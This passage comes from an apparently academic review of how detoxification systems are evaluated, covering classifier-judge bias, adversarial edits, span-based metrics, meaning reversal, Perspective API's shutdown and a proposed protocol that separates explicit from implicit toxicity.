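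Bhan et al. and Lee et al. therefore both used a different classifier as the judge. This catches the guiding classifier's mistakes if the judge doesn't share them. But if both classifiers learned toxicity mainly from insults and profanity, both may pass a sarcastic rewrite, so their agreement isn't evidence that the sarcasm is gone.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tested DExperts, a text generation method that steers a language model with an expert and an anti-expert, much as MaRCo does when it fills gaps. Perspective API rated 100% of the continuations safe on ordinary prompts and 98.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate. They interpreted the drop as a loss of robustness. But the steering models were trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues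 report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate. The true share of safe continuations on the ToxiGen prompts could therefore be much lower than 98.5%.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a method for training less toxic language models. It usually measures toxicity with Detoxify, which was trained mostly on explicit examples, so its test for implicit toxicity used a classifier trained on ToxiGen instead. By that classifier's scores, the average maximum toxicity of a model's output fell from 0.548 to 0.245 with the new training, but only to 0.450 when the training data was filtered by a word list. A specialised classifier also misses some cases, so people still need to check a sample of its verdicts.

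The choice of test texts can also favour the guide. XDetox's classifier comes from Dale and colleagues, who chose as the Jigsaw test sentences those that their classifier scored highest. XDetox's guide would probably miss very few of them.

### Edits that fool a classifier but not a reader

An adversarial example is a text changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let $f$ be the classifier's verdict and $h$ the verdict of human readers. For a toxic text $x$ and an edited version $x'$ that stays close to it, the two outcomes differ only in the last column:

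| | $f(x)$ | $f(x')$ | $h(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxified text | toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic |
| Adversarial example | toxic | non-toxic | toxic |

A counterfactual search uses only the classifier's output and the distance between the texts, so it can't distinguish an edit that removes the toxicity from one that only fools the classifier. Rewarding small edits makes this worse, because the smallest edit that changes the classifier's label can be smaller than the one needed to make the text non-toxic to a reader. A system may change a harmless word that the classifier relied on, leave the insult in place, and still score very well on the usual measures.

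Bhan and colleagues warn that someone could use a detoxifier to get hateful posts past a filter. They suggest detecting such posts by comparing their embeddings with those of the classifier's training data, and retraining the classifier often as vocabulary changes. An evaluation can use a simpler check and look for rewrites that pass the classifier but still contain the words people marked as toxic.

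### Four ways to count successes

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used toxic spans to compare two systems that rewrite whole comments. CAE-T5 was trained on separate sets of toxic and civil comments and often adds content that wasn't in the original. SED-T5 was trained on 2,222 pairs of toxic comments and human rewrites and stays closer to the original. They tested both systems on comments from Civil Comments, with spans marked by their best span detector, and on ToxicSpans, with spans marked by people.

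| Percentage of posts | Civil Comments: CAE-T5 | Civil Comments: SED-T5 | ToxicSpans: CAE-T5 | ToxicSpans: SED-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts: judged non-toxic | 75.0 | 52.2 | 92.9 | 65.6 |
| Posts with a span: judged non-toxic | 83.4 | 67.3 | 92.5 | 63.7 |
| Posts with a span: every span rephrased | 86.7 | 64.1 | 96.9 | 62.0 |
| Posts with a span: every span rephrased and judged non-toxic | 83.2 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 54.7 |

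A span counts as rephrased even if the system changed only part of it, for example by replacing "total idiot" with "total fool". The last row is stricter because the classifier must also label the result non-toxic.

Comparing the measures separates two kinds of failure. On ToxicSpans, SED-T5 rephrased every span that people had marked as toxic in 62.0% of the posts that had one, but only 54.7% also passed the classifier. In the other 7.3%, the new wording was apparently still toxic. In total, 63.7% of the rewrites passed the classifier, so 9.0% passed with at least one marked span unchanged. Some of those spans may be harmless in their new context, and some of the posts may have passed the classifier even before rewriting. A reader would probably still find the remaining rewrites toxic.

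### Are posts without a span impossible to detoxify?

The detector found no toxic span in 67.4% of the Civil Comments test posts. Leaving these posts out raised SED-T5's accuracy from 52.2% to 67.3%. Pavlopoulos and colleagues say that rewriting such posts may be "mission impossible", even for people. If nobody can point to the toxic part, a system may have to change the post beyond recognition to make it civil, and counting these posts may reward it for inventing content.

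CAE-T5's results support this warning about accuracy. Judging from the figures, it made about 71% of the posts without a span non-toxic, compared with about 45% for SED-T5. CAE-T5's rewrites were also much less similar to the originals, so some of its lead probably comes from changing the subject.

But the argument doesn't fit ToxicSpans. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that 48.7% of its posts have no span, and that leaving these out slightly lowered both systems' accuracy. This means the classifier accepted rewrites of posts without a span slightly more often than rewrites of the others. They call the changes negligible and attribute them to the smaller number of such posts, but these posts make up almost half the dataset. A better explanation is that many of them weren't very toxic in the first place, since most annotators didn't find 41% of the posts toxic when a sample of ToxicSpans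 was re-annotated.

"No span" can mean that the detector missed an insult, that raters disagreed, that the post is barely toxic, or that its toxicity is implicit. Only in the last case might a rewrite be impossible. Excluding posts without a span makes the results look cleaner, but it also removes sarcasm and insinuation from the test, so a system that never repaired a sarcastic remark would score no worse. Evaluations should report separate results for posts with and without a span.

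### What people do with marked words

To see how people handle explicit toxicity, Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran their span detector on 2,778 comments that crowdworkers had rewritten. It found at least one toxic span in 1,354 of them. The crowdworkers had rephrased every span in all but 6 of those comments. In most of the 6, they had softened the context instead, for example by changing "he's not that stupid" to "he's not stupid".

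When a comment has an identifiable toxic word, people nearly always change it, which supports the idea of target-then-replace. But this doesn't show that changing the word is enough, because the crowdworkers were also free to reword the rest of the comment.

The detector also flagged 93 of the human rewrites. Some were only half civil, such as "how narcissistic do you have to be?", where the writer had only removed a mild expletive. Other flags were false alarms, such as "useless" in "most of the information is totally useless". A span detector alone is therefore no more reliable than a classifier alone for judging rewrites.

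Pavlopoulos and colleagues didn't analyse how people rewrote the other 1,424 comments, which had no detected span. These comments would be the more useful half for studying implicit toxicity. But the collection contains only comments with a rewrite, so it can't show how often people would give up on rewriting one.

### When the rewrite reverses the meaning

The most serious error in XDetox's published examples passes every usual check. The system turned a complaint that diversity had ruined the country into praise by changing only "ruined" to "great" and "gaydom" to "inclusion". The other eight words are the same, and the new sentence is fluent and not rude. If a website published it under the writer's name, readers would think the writer held the opposite opinion.

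An obscene insult about people in the music industry similarly became "theyre the biggest names in the music industry". In both cases, the system replaced a negative word with a positive one that fits the same place in the sentence.

The human evaluation of XDetox couldn't have caught this. The instructions mentioned keeping the meaning, but Lee and colleagues asked the crowdworkers only which of two rewrites was less toxic and which was more fluent. Protasov and colleagues asked annotators to judge, yes or no, whether a rewrite kept the meaning. A more direct test is to show people only the rewrite and ask what its writer thinks of diversity.

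This post may have no faithful, non-toxic rewrite. "Diversity has harmed this country" drops the mocking word but keeps the hostility towards a group, and some readers would still find it toxic. A system that leaves the post alone and reports that it can't be repaired should score better than one that reverses its meaning, but accuracy and the joint score give the higher score to the reversal.

### The end of Perspective API

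Perspective API produced the toxicity scores for XDetox and the systems compared with it. The API still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw will switch it off at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another service.

Perspective scores from different years were already hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts, with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. A system tested later could therefore look safer without being any better. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

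Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. The archive can't score new rewrites, so comparing a future system with XDetox will mean running both and using another judge. None of the available replacements is ideal:

- Detoxify is free to download, but it learned from Jigsaw's competition data and so shares Perspective's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone. The judge for CF-Detox was one of its models.
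- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but the model behind it can change without a new name, as Perspective's did.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded and take a written definition of what to flag. Their verdicts depend on that wording, and Surana and colleagues cite evidence that both often class hateful metaphors as harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. If a language model is the judge, researchers should publish its prompt and settings.

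### A protocol that keeps explicit and implicit cases apart

A single success rate can hide a complete failure on implicit toxicity. Suppose a test set has 800 explicit and 200 implicit texts. A system that repairs 95% of the explicit texts and 20% of the implicit ones scores 80% overall, and so does a system that repairs every explicit text and no implicit ones.

The following procedure would show the difference:

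1. Have several people read each test text before any system rewrites it. Put it in the explicit group if most of them mark the same toxic words, and in the implicit group if most find it toxic but can't mark such words. Report texts on which they disagree about the toxicity separately.
2. Run the system on every text, including those that its own classifier considers harmless. If it leaves a toxic text unchanged, count that as a missed case.
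3. Score the originals and the rewrites with a classifier that played no part in choosing words or candidates. Record its version. For the explicit group, also report how many rewrites changed every marked span.
4. Show people the rewrites without the originals and ask whether each is toxic and what it implies. Then show them the originals and ask whether the non-toxic claims survived, and whether any claim was reversed.
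5. Give the results for the two groups side by side: the share repaired, the share still toxic, the share with lost or reversed meaning, and the share the system declined to rewrite. Include unchanged texts and, where they exist, human rewrites for comparison.

The group of implicitly toxic texts needs to be large enough to support a conclusion. With 100 texts, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 texts.
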